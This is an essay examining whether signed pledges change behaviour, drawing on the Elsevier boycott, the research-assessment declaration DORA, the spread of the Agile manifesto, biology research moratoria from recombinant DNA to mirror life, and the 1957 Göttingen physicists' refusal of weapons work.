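Some people avoided the career risk by not signing. In the comments on Aaronson's *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum*, Qiaochu Yuan, who hoped to become a researcher, said that an Elsevier journal might be the best place for a paper in a few years. Yuan decided to spread news of the boycott but not to join it for now. Henry Cohn replied that there were enough other journals to make the risk minimal, even for junior people, but agreed that caution was reasonable. If many people who would find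 the promise hard to keep don't sign, signers will keep it more often than scientists in general would. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) proposes conditional pledges for people in Yuan's position, so that nobody has to take the risk alone.

A more recent walkout from a management journal shows that a protest can harm people who didn't organise it. Mustafa Ozbilgin, who studied the walkout with Milena Tekeste, told Times Higher Education that its leaders were often professors and deans with secure contracts (*‘Hypocritical’ journal walkout ‘left junior researchers in lurch’*). They encouraged early-career researchers to withdraw papers from the journal that would have made it much easier to find an academic job. Nine months later, he said, many of those researchers still had no jobs. Academic jobs are scarce, so some would have been unemployed anyway, but they had given up a valuable credential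 that the leaders no longer needed.

### The declaration on research assessment

Scientists would have less reason to fear joining boycotts if hiring committees ignored the names of journals. *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), published in 2013, recommends against using journal impact factors, which measure how often a journal's recent articles are cited, as a substitute for judging a scientist's own work in "hiring, promotion or funding decisions". More than 3,000 organisations in 165 countries have signed it, according to *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*.

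Here, too, the signer often doesn't control the decision. A university's leaders sign, but panels of academics choose whom to hire, usually in private. *Setting the right tone*, which describes reforms at the University of Glasgow, warns that even removing every mention of impact factors from the paperwork doesn't guarantee that panels will stop using them. Glasgow therefore asks applicants to describe in 100 words why a piece of research matters and what they contributed to it, which at least gives panels something else to consider.

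DORA does little to check whether signatories comply with its declaration. Under its policy on organisational signers, it looks for a public statement of support but doesn't certify compliance, and it can't respond to people who privately report a signatory for ignoring the principles (DORA, 2024). *Changing how we evaluate research is difficult, but not impossible* acknowledges that signatures have not been enough to change how institutions assess research, and describes the campaign's move from collecting signatures to offering practical guidance.

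No published study appears to have tracked whether signatories hire or promote people differently after they sign. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review* examined universities' written rules for promotion, but none of the institutions in its sample had signed, and it suggests studying signatories in future research. Hurrell (2023), in *Research Assessment Reform, Non-Traditional Research Outputs, and Digital Repositories*, studied British signatories but asked a narrower question: how actively their libraries' online archives promoted the collection of non-traditional research outputs.

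A university's assurance that it will count a particular journal's papers may be more useful to a job applicant than its general support for DORA. After the biology journal *eLife* moved away from the impact factor, it asked institutions around the world whether they would still count its papers. UKSG's *Over 100 institutions and funders confirm recognition of eLife papers* (2025) reports that more than 100 institutions and funders said they would, including in hiring and promotion. Panels could still privately mark those papers down, but an applicant to one of these institutions can point to its written answer.

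## How the Agile manifesto spread, and what teams did with it

The *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* is the best-known signed text in software, and the way of working it describes has become common in much of the industry. That makes it a natural candidate for a signed text that changed a whole profession. Unlike the pledge scientists signed to boycott Elsevier, though, it contains no promise that outsiders could check.

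Seventeen people wrote the manifesto at the Snowbird ski resort in Utah on 11–13 February 2001. Many promoted their own methods. Jim Highsmith, one of the seventeen, calls the group "sometimes competitors to each other" in *History*, his account on the manifesto's website. Two of the methods were Extreme Programming (XP), in which programmers work in pairs and write a test before the code that has to pass it, and Scrum, in which a team works in short "sprints" that should each end with something it could deliver. The seventeen all disliked processes that produced piles of documents. The usual example is the "waterfall", in which a project finishes its requirements, then the design, then the code, with no plan to go back.

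The manifesto states four preferences. Its authors value people and how they work together above processes and tools, software that works above thorough documentation, collaborating with customers above negotiating contracts, and responding to change above sticking to a plan. They add that the less favoured item in each pair also has value. By April they had published twelve principles, which are closer to practical advice. For example, developers and business people should work together daily.

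Ward Cunningham, who ran the website, suggested collecting "dozens or even hundreds of names" from the public. The first person signed on 10 October 2001. In *Agile Signatory*, Martin Fowler (2011), who was also at Snowbird, reports that the list had 10,104 names by March 2011, although nobody had campaigned for signatures. Morris, in *Becoming a signatory to the Agile Manifesto*, gives a count of 14,417 for September 2013 and reports that signing closed in 2016. *Independent Signatories of The Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (2016), a page of the site's list, shows people still signing up to 10 July that year.

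Signing the manifesto does not involve a promise, so there is no follow-through rate to calculate. A few signers volunteered a promise in the comment box. One, on the list's page for mid-January 2016, agreed to adhere to the principles "in any and all projects". Another signer, on the preceding page, wrote that agile principles "cannot be disagreed with". If that is true, we can learn very little about people from the fact that they signed.

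### Old methods, new name

The practices the manifesto recommended were already decades old. Larman and Basili (2003), in *Iterative and Incremental Development*, trace software projects that worked in short repeated cycles back to the 1950s. Gerald Weinberg told them that his colleagues in Los Angeles were developing software incrementally by 1957, and that their technique on one large simulation was, as far as he could tell, "indistinguishable from XP" (Extreme Programming). Much of the same team went on to NASA's Project Mercury, where developers worked in half-day cycles and wrote tests before each small addition.

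Some early iterative projects were large. In 1972 IBM used four cycles of about six months each to build the command system for the first US Trident submarine, which had over a million lines of code. IBM faced a penalty of $100,000 a day for late delivery. Developers of a US Navy helicopter system spent 200 person-years on it and delivered it in 45 monthly instalments. The Space Shuttle's main flight software took 17 cycles over 31 months because its requirements kept changing. Even Winston Royce, whose 1970 article many engineers regard as the origin of the waterfall method, recommended building a new kind of system twice and delivering the second version.

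XP and Scrum were also spreading before the Snowbird meeting. Dave Thomas, another of the seventeen, recalls in his pragdave blog post *Some Agile History* (2007) that XP "had just taken off" and Scrum was "making waves". Scott Ambler, writing in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's (2007), credits the manifesto with naming methods that had been growing in popularity for several years.

The manifesto gave these methods a shared name. Before 2001 people had called them "lightweight", which some of the seventeen found vaguely insulting, according to *Writing The Agile Manifesto* (Fowler, 2006). They settled on "agile" at the meeting. Agreeing on a word is like agreeing on a restaurant in Farrell and Rabin's example. Once the promoters of most rival methods call their work agile, each gains by doing the same, because readers and clients will be looking for that word.

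The first seventeen signatures probably mattered here in a way that later ones did not, because a group of rivals was more convincing than one person. If a single consultant had announced a new name for everybody's methods, it would have looked like an advertisement.

### Did adoption follow the signatures?

The list's pages hold about 50 names each, so their dates show how fast people were signing. In 2002, a page of 48 names took 45 days to fill, from late May to mid-July, or about one signature a day. In mid-2016, a page of 50 took 13 days, or nearly four a day. In Fowler's data, the number of new signers per month rose between 2004 and 2008.

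Surveys disagree about when companies adopted agile methods. InfoQ's *Results of Agile Adoption Survey 2008* (2008) reports that, in Ambler's annual surveys of people in the industry, the share whose organisations had adopted agile techniques was 65% in 2006 and 69% in both 2007 and 2008. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agile is the new normal* (2017) draws on a survey of 601 developers and IT professionals. Of the 475 whose firms had adopted agile methods to some extent by 2014, only 13% dated the adoption to 2008 or earlier. That is about 10% of the whole sample, compared with Ambler's 69% for 2008.

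In a third series of surveys, Murphy, Bird and colleagues (2013) questioned 1,969 developers, testers and project managers at a single company, Microsoft, in five rounds (*Have Agile Techniques been the Silver Bullet for Software Development at Microsoft?*).

| Year | Signatures so far | Ambler's surveys: organisation uses agile techniques | Microsoft staff: use agile techniques | Hewlett Packard survey: share of eventual adopters that had adopted |
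| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | | 65% | 34% | 8% |
| 2007 | | 69% | 51% | 11% |
| 2008 | 6,688 | 69% | 56% | 13% |
| 2009 | | | 49% | 17% |
| 2010 | | | | 37% |
| 2011 | 10,104 (March) | | | 46% |
| 2012 | | | 57% | 67% |
| 2013 | 14,417 (September) | | | 90% |

Ambler's figures are probably too high as a measure of ordinary practice. He asked whether an organisation had adopted *any* agile techniques, so a bank with one XP team among a hundred would count. People interested in agile development are also more likely to answer a survey about it.

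The Hewlett Packard figures are probably too low for the early years. Respondents had to remember when their firm adopted agile methods, and 289 of the 601 were between 24 and 34, so many of them were students in 2006. Someone who joined a firm in 2010 and found a Scrum team there may well have dated the firm's adoption to 2010. Firms that tried agile methods early and gave up are not counted as adopters. Hewlett Packard, which sold agile software tools, describes 2009–2010 as the turning point, but its figures rise just as steeply in 2012 and 2013.

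Microsoft's surveys avoid some of these problems because staff of the same company answered the same question. But only about a third of those invited replied, and they decided for themselves what counted as agile.

The order of events depends on the survey. By Ambler's count, most organisations were using agile techniques before most signers had signed, but by Hewlett Packard's, thousands of people signed before most firms changed anything. Hewlett Packard's order is consistent with the signatures causing the change, but it would also appear if enthusiasts both signed and adopted agile early.

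The signers' comments suggest that signing often reflected practices or beliefs people already had. Of the 33 people who left a comment on the 2002 page, at least seven said that they had already worked this way or had long believed in it. A US Army officer wrote that his team had been using the principles for several years and that he was glad the approach now had a name. Morris had used agile practices since 1997 and signed in 2008. By contrast, one signer on the 2002 page had clearly changed his mind. After years of promoting lengthy requirements analysis, he declared that he could now "dismount my high horse and get some work done". Presumably, reading about agile methods had changed his mind before he signed.

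No published study appears to have compared signers' work before and after they signed. Such a comparison would be possible for some signers, because the list gives names and dates, and many programmers contribute to open-source projects, whose release dates are public. A researcher could check whether signers' projects began to release more often than similar projects whose developers never signed.

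### How an industry came to expect agile

If the manifesto worked at all, it worked mostly through norm diffusion, on people who never signed it. The standard account of norm diffusion comes from international politics. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a three-stage "life cycle" in which a norm emerges, then cascades, and finally people internalise it and stop debating it. People have different motives at each stage.

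Brown's reading notes, *Finnemore and Sikkink*, explain the first two stages. Norms emerge because "norm entrepreneurs" are convinced that something has to change and use existing organisations to persuade others. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which states adopt it because of pressure from other states, even if nobody at home is asking for it.

The agile movement fits the first stage well. The seventeen had a shared name and a short text to rally people. Some had already published books, including Kent Beck's introduction to XP. In late 2001 several of them and some newcomers founded a non-profit, the Agile Alliance, whose annual conference became the movement's showcase. The conference drew more than 2,300 people from 40 countries in 2015. The following year, the organisation received over 1,300 proposals for 200 speaking slots (Agile Alliance, 2016).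 By then it had more than 21,000 members and subscribers, well above the last published count of signatures.

Consultancies helped spread agile methods by selling them to companies. Fowler's employer, Thoughtworks, preferred to do all its work this way and increasingly tried to accept only clients who would allow it. Many clients hired the firm for its agile expertise, often to teach their own staff. Fowler adds that the firm came to attract people who wanted to work this way. Some of the difference between agile firms and others must therefore reflect who chose to work there.

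Managers then began to want agile for their own reasons, as we'd expect in a cascade. In Ambler's 2008 survey, 78.2% of IT managers thought their organisation was doing agile, compared with 61.4% of developers. Ambler had expected the opposite, with teams adopting the methods without telling their managers. He suspected that developers had a stricter standard for what counted as agile, and feared that managers would water it down to earn an "agile gold star".

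People can buy an agile credential by taking a short course to become a certified Scrum Master, the member of a Scrum team who looks after its process. Robert Martin, who convened the Snowbird meeting, has said that certification brought large numbers of people into the movement, but also that many people came away from a two-day course believing it had made them agile. A woman who signed the manifesto in January 2016 mentioned that she was getting certified to "advance in my career". In Spence's terms the certificate is a weak signal, because two days in a classroom are about as easy for an indifferent manager as for a committed one.

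Trainers also have a reason to promote the Agile name whether or not practice changes, because they earn the same fee even if their students go back and work exactly as before. Agile 2's *why us* quotes a contract clause that stops trainers for the Scrum Alliance, one of the certifying bodies, from promoting certification courses that compete with the Alliance's own. Agile 2 is a rival movement and has an interest in making the Scrum Alliance look bad. Still, commercial competition of this kind would help explain how a four-line statement of values reached so many companies without a campaign for signatures.

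Brown accuses Finnemore and Sikkink of circular reasoning because they infer that a norm exists from the behaviour that the norm is supposed to explain. It would be easy to make the same mistake here by saying that teams hold daily meetings because agile is the norm, when our only evidence for the norm is those meetings.

Hewlett Packard's survey report says that some respondents may have exaggerated their use of agile methods because of social pressure, and it calls agile a "normative expectation". If people feel obliged to say they are agile when they aren't, that is some evidence that the norm exists independently of what they do. It is also a good reason to distrust the adoption figures.

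### What cheap releases would have done anyway

The main rival explanation is that releasing software became much cheaper. Murphy and colleagues point out that Microsoft used to ship products in boxes to businesses, which tested each version at length before installing it. Frequent releases would have burdened these customers. Then companies began to distribute software electronically or run it on their own servers, and customers came to welcome frequent updates.

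A little arithmetic shows how much this could explain. Suppose a team finishes features at a steady rate, each release costs F, and the company would lose W if a whole year's features each waited a year to reach customers. With n evenly spaced releases a year, a finished feature waits on average half the gap between releases, or 1/(2n) of a year. The yearly cost is

nF + W/(2n),

which is lowest when n = √(W/(2F)).

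If W is $2 million and each release costs $1 million in discs, shipping and testing, the best plan is one release a year. If the cost of a release falls to $10,000, the best plan is ten releases a year, or one roughly every five weeks. The company would make this change even if nobody there read a manifesto or changed what they value.

In his 2001 account, Highsmith mentioned e-business and the web as reasons for companies to change, and a signer from the internet industry wrote in 2002 that agile methods were "unavoidable" for anyone building web applications to a deadline. The Trident and Shuttle teams worked in cycles long before releases were cheap, but both the projects and their budgets were exceptional.

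The low cost of releasing software online is a less convincing explanation for other agile habits. Being able to update a website doesn't create a need for daily stand-up meetings. Yet at Microsoft, these meetings showed the largest difference between staff who called themselves agile and those who didn't, a gap of 48 percentage points. The three most common practices were code review, unit testing (automatic checks on small pieces of code) and automatic builds, and non-agile staff were slightly more likely to use them. All three were standard at Microsoft and had good tools to support them. Tools and economics may have spread the engineering practices, while the agile name mainly spread the meetings.

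Of all the texts that technical workers have signed, the Agile manifesto probably has the strongest connection with a mass change in practice. There is fairly good evidence that its text mattered, because the industry adopted the word "agile", which seventeen people had picked, and organised its conferences and training around it. The thousands of later signatures may have reassured a few hesitant managers, but there is very little evidence that they mattered. People added their names unprompted as they came across the website, and nobody has shown that a company changed because of the list.

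Translations could offer a better test of whether the text itself changes practice. If it does, adoption should speed up in a country after the manifesto is translated into its main language. The first translation, into Swedish, appeared in February 2010, and by March 2011 the manifesto had been translated into 22 languages. The comparison would still be imperfect, because volunteers are most likely to translate a manifesto where interest is already growing, and many programmers can read the English version.

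### Agile in name and in practice

Adoption surveys mostly count people who say they are agile. When Murphy and colleagues asked Microsoft staff about individual practices, agile and non-agile respondents looked similar. On average, 75.2% of agile practitioners used a given practice, compared with 63.5% of the others. The true gap may be wider, because respondents could skip questions, and non-agile staff who found the list irrelevant may have done so. But one interviewee who at first insisted "We are not an agile team" later agreed that the team "strived for agility". Between 2006 and 2012, the share of staff who called themselves agile rose from 34% to 57%, but use of few individual practices showed any strong trend.

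In *What Makes Agile Software Development Agile?* (2021), Kuhrmann, Tell and colleagues report a 2017 survey that asked people around the world to rate eleven parts of a project, such as coding, testing and risk management, on a scale from fully traditional to fully agile. Only 83 of the 556 respondents (15%) gave consistent answers across their project, whether agile, traditional or balanced. Nine rated every part fully agile, and seven rated every part fully traditional. Coding tended to be agile, while risk management leaned towards traditional methods.

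The researchers also tested whether any of 24 named methods or 36 practices went with a different rating. They tested 660 combinations against a very strict threshold for significance, and 146 passed. Practices went with a different rating more often than methods did, so whether a team integrates its code continuously may be a better guide to its agility than which branded method it follows. But no method or practice guaranteed agility or ruled it out. All of these findings are weaker because the ratings were respondents' own opinions, and somebody who says "we do Scrum" is likely to rate the project as agile for that reason alone. The researchers also recruited people through personal contacts, conferences and social media, which they acknowledge may have tilted the sample towards agile.

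A team can mix methods without being hypocritical. About 15% of the respondents worked on software whose failure could harm someone's health or life, and a team like that has good reason to plan its risk management in detail. This differs from what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation adopts the words of a norm without changing its daily practice.

Imagine eight programmers at an insurance company whose managers have announced that the department is going agile. The Monday status meeting becomes a daily stand-up, the requirements document becomes a backlog, and the project manager becomes a Scrum Master after a two-day course. But the contract still fixes every feature and a delivery date fourteen months away. Testers in another building still get the code at the end, and the claims staff who will use the software won't see it until then. In the fourth month, a claims handler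 asks for a change to a form, and the company says it will consider the request after launch.

Everyone on this team could truthfully report in a survey that they hold stand-ups, keep a backlog and work in sprints. A researcher would learn more by asking how long the last user request took to reach the finished software. Some teams at Microsoft, by contrast, used many of the practices but none of the vocabulary. If both kinds of team are common, surveys can overstate the manifesto's influence and understate the use of iterative methods.

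Several of the manifesto's authors think decoupling is widespread. Most of them gave podcast interviews in 2016 and 2017, and few wanted to change the wording. Ron Jeffries said he would add a line saying they really meant it, especially the part about working software. Arie van Bennekum complained of teams that deliver software in one sprint and test it in the next. Another author described people who believe they are agile because they have a backlog and a three-hour stand-up meeting.

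These are experienced observers, but they have a stake in the answer. If every failed project is judged not to have been properly agile, no failure can count against agile methods. Murphy and colleagues found that some enthusiasts seemed to believe that "if agile doesn't work for you, then you're doing it wrong", and suspected that this attitude drove other engineers away. They also found obstacles that had little to do with sincerity. Microsoft ranked employees against their teammates, so programmers who reviewed a colleague's code were helping someone they were competing with for a ranking.

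Practice may also differ from words because people can agree with the values and dislike what follows from them. In *Measuring Agile Agreement*, Matton, Simonofski and colleagues (2025) built one questionnaire about the manifesto's four values and another about its twelve principles, and gave both to 113 people, mostly IT professionals in Belgium. In the first, people answer, for instance, whether it is crucial to keep taking in feedback from the client. In the second, they have to choose between working with users every day and working from written specifications.

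Agreement between the two scores was moderate, at 0.54 where 1 is perfect, and the scores diverged more among people who were keener on agile overall. Matton and colleagues suggest that almost anyone can endorse customer collaboration in the abstract, but that some of the same people find daily meetings with customers impractical. That is plausible, although the format may account for part of the gap, because the values questionnaire let people agree with everything while the principles questionnaire forced them to give something up. The manifesto's signers endorsed only the abstract values, which are easier to agree with. Both questionnaires also measure opinions, so the gap between what people endorse and what they do at work could be larger still.

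There is little survey evidence so far on how agile teams have changed now that AI writes much of their code. *Towards a Closer Collaboration Between Practice and Research in Agile Software Development* (Neumann, Schön and colleagues, 2025) names AI as one of the disruptive changes that researchers are struggling to keep up with, but it summarises a workshop whose group discussion had six participants. It also cites a review that found researchers studying large-scale agile had focused too much on frameworks and too little on the manifesto's principles.

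AI could move teams toward the manifesto's values or away from them. When code is easy to write and rewrite, teams can more easily respond to a customer's change of mind, much as easier releases helped them ship often. But a team that gives an AI written instructions may need more detailed specifications than before, and the manifesto ranks documentation below working software. Asking how soon a user sees each change, and whether the team still alters its plans in response, would reveal more about which way a team has gone than asking whether it is agile.

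## Research pauses and refusals in biology and physics

Biologists and physicists have several times signed documents promising to stop or refuse a particular kind of work, whereas the Agile manifesto didn't ask its signers to give anything up. Some agreed to a moratorium, a temporary halt to research, because they feared what an experiment might produce. A moratorium can fail if a single laboratory goes ahead. Others refused to work on weapons, but this can fail too, because the people building the weapons may hire somebody else.

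| Case | Signers | Who could enforce it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | 11 biologists | Nobody at first, then the main US funder | No known breach before funding rules replaced it |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Funders | Held for a year, then funding rules replaced it |
| Calls against heritable genome editing, 2015 | Several groups of scientists | National authorities | A scientist who hadn't signed edited embryos that became babies |
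| AI protein design commitments, 2024 | More than 90 scientists at launch | Funders and DNA suppliers, for one promise | Nobody has checked |
| Mirror life warning, 2024 | 38 scientists | Funders | No known project to create it |
| Refusal of nuclear weapons work, West Germany, 1957 | 18 physicists | Nobody | No known breach, but no German bomb to work on |
| Refusal of missile defence money, US, 1985 | More than 7,000 scientists and engineers | Nobody | The programme found other researchers |

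### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy them. By the summer of 1973, American researchers had used it to give *E. coli*, a common human gut bacterium, genes for resisting an antibiotic. Worried colleagues went to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg had already put off an experiment of his own with DNA from a tumour virus because he couldn't be certain it was safe for his staff.

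In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria didn't already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They urged only caution about other animal DNA, so much recombinant DNA research could continue.

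The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause on recombinant DNA experiments the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this presumably means only that nobody discovered a breach.

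Even so, the evidence that a signed text changed what people did is better here than for most pledges. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists had been requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, for the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Some of them would probably have gone ahead without the letter, so it mattered for them. Berg had stopped two years before he signed, so his own restraint is a selection effect.

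To bring the pause to an end, Berg and his colleagues also asked for an international meeting early the next year and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines. About 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end, according to their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). They decided, though not unanimously, that the work should go on under strict precautions.

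### How a funder turned the promise into a rule

NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and exit showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

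NIH funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Scientists who ignored the letter before 1976 risked their colleagues' disapproval, and those who broke the guidelines after that also risked losing their funding.

The known breaches date from after the rules came in. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* discusses three. At the University of California, San Francisco, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a plasmid that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. His group was racing a team at Harvard and could have lost by waiting. He destroyed the bacteria in March, less than three weeks after learning of the violation, and the group repeated the work with a certified plasmid. In another case, researchers at Harvard did recombinant experiments without the required agreement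 between the university and NIH.

The third and most serious breach came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He did not have his university's approval. NIH cut off some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his division.

The rules lasted much longer than the voluntary pause and covered far more experiments. There were also officials to investigate suspected violations, so a breach would have been harder to hide than in 1974. These cases therefore don't show that scientists respected the pause more than the rules.

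Rules also bind people who have changed their minds. The geneticist James Watson signed the 1974 letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. By then he would have needed to persuade NIH to change its rules. If the pause had still depended on signatures, he could have stopped observing it, and perhaps others would have too.

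The guidelines left a large gap because they didn't bind companies that took no NIH money. They included an amendment procedure, which let NIH relax them as experience showed the dangers were small. Asilomar and the guidelines together probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

### The bird flu pause

By January 2012, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Many scientists feared that such a virus might escape or that somebody might copy it. That month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days.

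The signers extended the pause to about a year, and nobody reported a breach. Few laboratories had the secure facilities and skill to do these experiments, and the heads of the leading groups had signed. NIH had also funded both groups. When the signers ended the pause in January 2013, they said that scientists with US funding should wait until the government set its conditions. The government published them the next month, requiring a special review before it would fund experiments likely to make H5N1 spread between mammals.

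Journals could have enforced restraint too, since scientists have less reason to do an experiment they can't publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details of how the two groups had made their viruses. The board later changed its mind, and both journals published full papers during the pause. So the signers gave up a year of further experiments but still got credit for the ones that had caused the alarm.

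The government's next intervention lasted longer, just over three years, and didn't depend on scientists volunteering to stop. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding a wider range of experiments that could make the flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.

### One scientist is enough

A moratorium becomes much harder to keep as more people become able to do the work. Suppose that each laboratory capable of a forbidden experiment has a 2% chance of going ahead, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is

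0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% with ten laboratories, and 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% with three hundred.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR moved biology toward the second situation. It made changing DNA cheap and fairly easy, and fertility clinics around the world already knew how to create and implant embryos. In March 2015 Berg, his fellow 1974 signer David Baltimore and 16 others published an article that strongly discouraged anyone from making genetic changes that a child would inherit. Another group asked scientists not to edit human embryos, even for research. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

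In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He hadn't signed the 2015 calls, so he broke no promise, and the people who did sign could all have kept theirs. But the signers wanted nobody to do this, and they had no authority over him.

Regulators, colleagues and journals didn't stop him either. Chinese guidelines already prohibited the experiment, but official investigators said that he had raised the money himself and forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans and didn't alert the authorities. No journal published the experiment, but the twins had been born before editors could refuse it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, which may well deter others more than another letter would.

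That year, Berg and 17 others from seven countries called for a global moratorium on heritable editing, to which each nation would commit itself. Public funders still have little leverage over privately funded companies. In 2025 one such company, Preventive in San Francisco, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. It said it wouldn't proceed to patients unless the research supported doing so.

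### Promises about protein design

Scientists who use AI to design new proteins published their own commitments in March 2024. The signers included David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year for protein design. Some of the promises are vague, such as avoiding research likely to do more harm than good. A much more specific one is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Making a new protein usually requires DNA that codes for it, so suppliers see many designs before anyone can build them.

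Nobody seems to have published a check of signers' purchases, although a university could do one from invoices. In April 2024 the US government announced that scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen, which would have made the promise a rule for many people who had never signed it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

Screening also has limits. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that suppliers' software often failed to recognise them. A software update fixed most of the problem. Before the update, a malicious customer could have evaded screening while technically keeping the commitment to order from an approved supplier.

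### Giving up mirror life in advance

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things mostly use only one of each. A "mirror" bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Since immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned against creating one, though Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that this was probably at least a decade away from being possible.

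The group recommended that nobody do research aimed at making mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Its members included recipients of a $3 million federal grant from 2019 to build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota halted her work on mirror cells. "We're not going to do it," ZME Science quotes her as saying.

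Adamala had evidently changed her mind by the time she signed, so signing probably didn't cause her to stop. Working through the risks with immunologists and ecologists may have. If that is common, the months that signers spend writing a scientific warning may be the most useful part of it.

Researchers seem to have heeded the warning so far. In Think Global Health, some of the scientists involved in it wrote that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They also wrote that work on mirror proteins should continue because it could lead to new drugs, but acknowledged that such advances bring mirror bacteria closer. A scientist can therefore follow the recommendation and still make it easier for someone else to create mirror bacteria.

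Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it wouldn't pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But funders have done less than NIH did in 1976. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's national research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse, and quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed by the lack of an immediate moratorium. The US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

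Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, so funders still have time, but for the same reason compliance so far is little evidence that the recommendation changes behavior. It will be tested more severely if a good laboratory becomes able to make one in two years.

### Did the signers simply expect to resume?

A sceptic could say that the biologists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012 gave up very little. They expected to start again soon, and a short break they controlled was better for them than a law written by politicians. On this reading, the pauses succeeded because they served the signers' interests.

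The documents partly support this. Neither Berg and his colleagues nor the flu researchers were considering giving up their field. Berg's group asked scientists to wait until there had been attempts to evaluate the hazards, and wanted a meeting within months. The flu researchers initially promised only a 60-day pause, and said they needed the time to explain the benefits and safety measures of their research.

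Fear of legislation is a less convincing explanation for the first letter. Congress made its main push for a law on recombinant DNA in 1977, three years after Berg and his colleagues signed. By then scientists had good reason to follow the NIH guidelines, since a scandal could have helped the bills pass. No bill passed, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted its own rules that year. Avoiding a law would also benefit all scientists, so an individual could still hope to do the experiment quietly while others refrained.

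A sincere promise to pause research is easier to keep when the pause has a known end date, so signers' expectation of resuming doesn't imply that their promise was empty. Suppose an experiment is worth 100 to a scientist if she does it now, and 20 less for each year she waits. She loses about 12 from a seven-month pause and all 100 from a permanent ban. If her reluctance to break her word and the expected damage to her reputation add up to 30, she'll keep the pause but break the ban.

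The 1974 pause gave its signers the time they wanted to write safety rules. But stopping research permanently requires either a strong rule or scientists who no longer want to do the work, as seems to be the case with mirror life.

### The German physicists of 1957

Physicists who refuse weapons work usually have no plan to resume. In the mid-1950s the West German government was considering tactical nuclear weapons for its new army. Leading nuclear physicists first tried to prevent this in private talks with the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*. On 12 April 1957 eighteen of them publicly declared that none of them would "take part in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons" (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957, *Göttingen Declaration*, in translation), but promised to keep working on peaceful atomic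 energy.

The signers would have been hard to replace. They included Otto Hahn, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had led much of Germany's wartime nuclear research. Steve Nadis wrote in the magazine Science for the People in 1988 that the declaration had "completely killed" a government plan for an atomic bomb.

The eighteen West German scientists who pledged in 1957 not to work on nuclear weapons apparently all kept their word, but their government wasn't asking them to build a bomb. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, and the public argument in 1957 was mostly about weapons that the United States would supply. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip the army with systems that could fire nuclear warheads. The warheads stayed under American control, and the plan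 didn't require any work from signers such as Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg.

The declaration may still have made a German bomb less likely by showing future ministers that it would be hard to staff. It was also useful to the signers. In a dissertation on the eighteen, Lorenz examines it partly as public relations for nuclear physicists and emphasises that they acted together for different reasons. A scientist who wanted public support for nuclear power stations had reason to distance himself from nuclear weapons.

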